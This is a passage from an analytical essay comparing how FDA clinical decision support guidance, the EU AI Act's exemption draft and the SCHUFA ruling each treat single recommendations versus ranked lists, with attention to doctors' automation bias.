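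Both pathways are reasonable for some patients with chronic back pain, and the program is used to determine which one suits the patient. Whether only one option is appropriate therefore depends on the program's answer, which the doctor is supposed to check. Another example allows software to show one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable" and several otherwise. If the software is overconfident, it will leave out the alternatives in the cases where a doctor most needs to see them.

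But the evidence behind the stricter rule is thin. The 2026 version moves automation bias to the fourth criterion and drops the statement that a single output makes it more likely, though it still warns that urgency increases the bias. Cooley complains that the agency supports its concern with only one article, from a 2004 aeronautics conference. Doctors may still be prone to automation bias, but it is unclear how much a list reduces it. A busy doctor can accept the first item on a ranked list as readily as a single recommendation. A list can also leave out the right answer, the harm Straitouri and colleagues studied.

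### Three answers about the same ranked list

The three approaches treat ranked lists differently. The FDA accepts a ranked list under its third criterion, because the doctor can see alternatives and choose among them. Under the Commission's draft, ranking the evidence in a visa file goes beyond a narrow procedural task, because the order expresses a judgement. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, a ranking of loan applicants could be an automated decision if the lender nearly always followed it.

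The AI Act, the Court of Justice and the FDA treat narrow outputs differently because each is trying to prevent a different problem. The AI Act's exemption is meant for software that has no material influence on a decision, so software can qualify by having a narrow task but not merely by having a short list of labels. The Court of Justice wanted to stop two companies from dividing a decision so that neither had to explain it, and the form of the output hardly matters for that purpose. The FDA worried that a doctor would follow a single answer without checking it, so in 2022 it treated the narrower output as riskier, but in 2026 it decided to tolerate that risk in some cases.

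A designer cannot satisfy all three by making the output shorter. Adding alternatives and reasons may help a doctor check a recommendation, but in an EU visa office the same additions could turn a filing program into one that evaluates the applicant's case.
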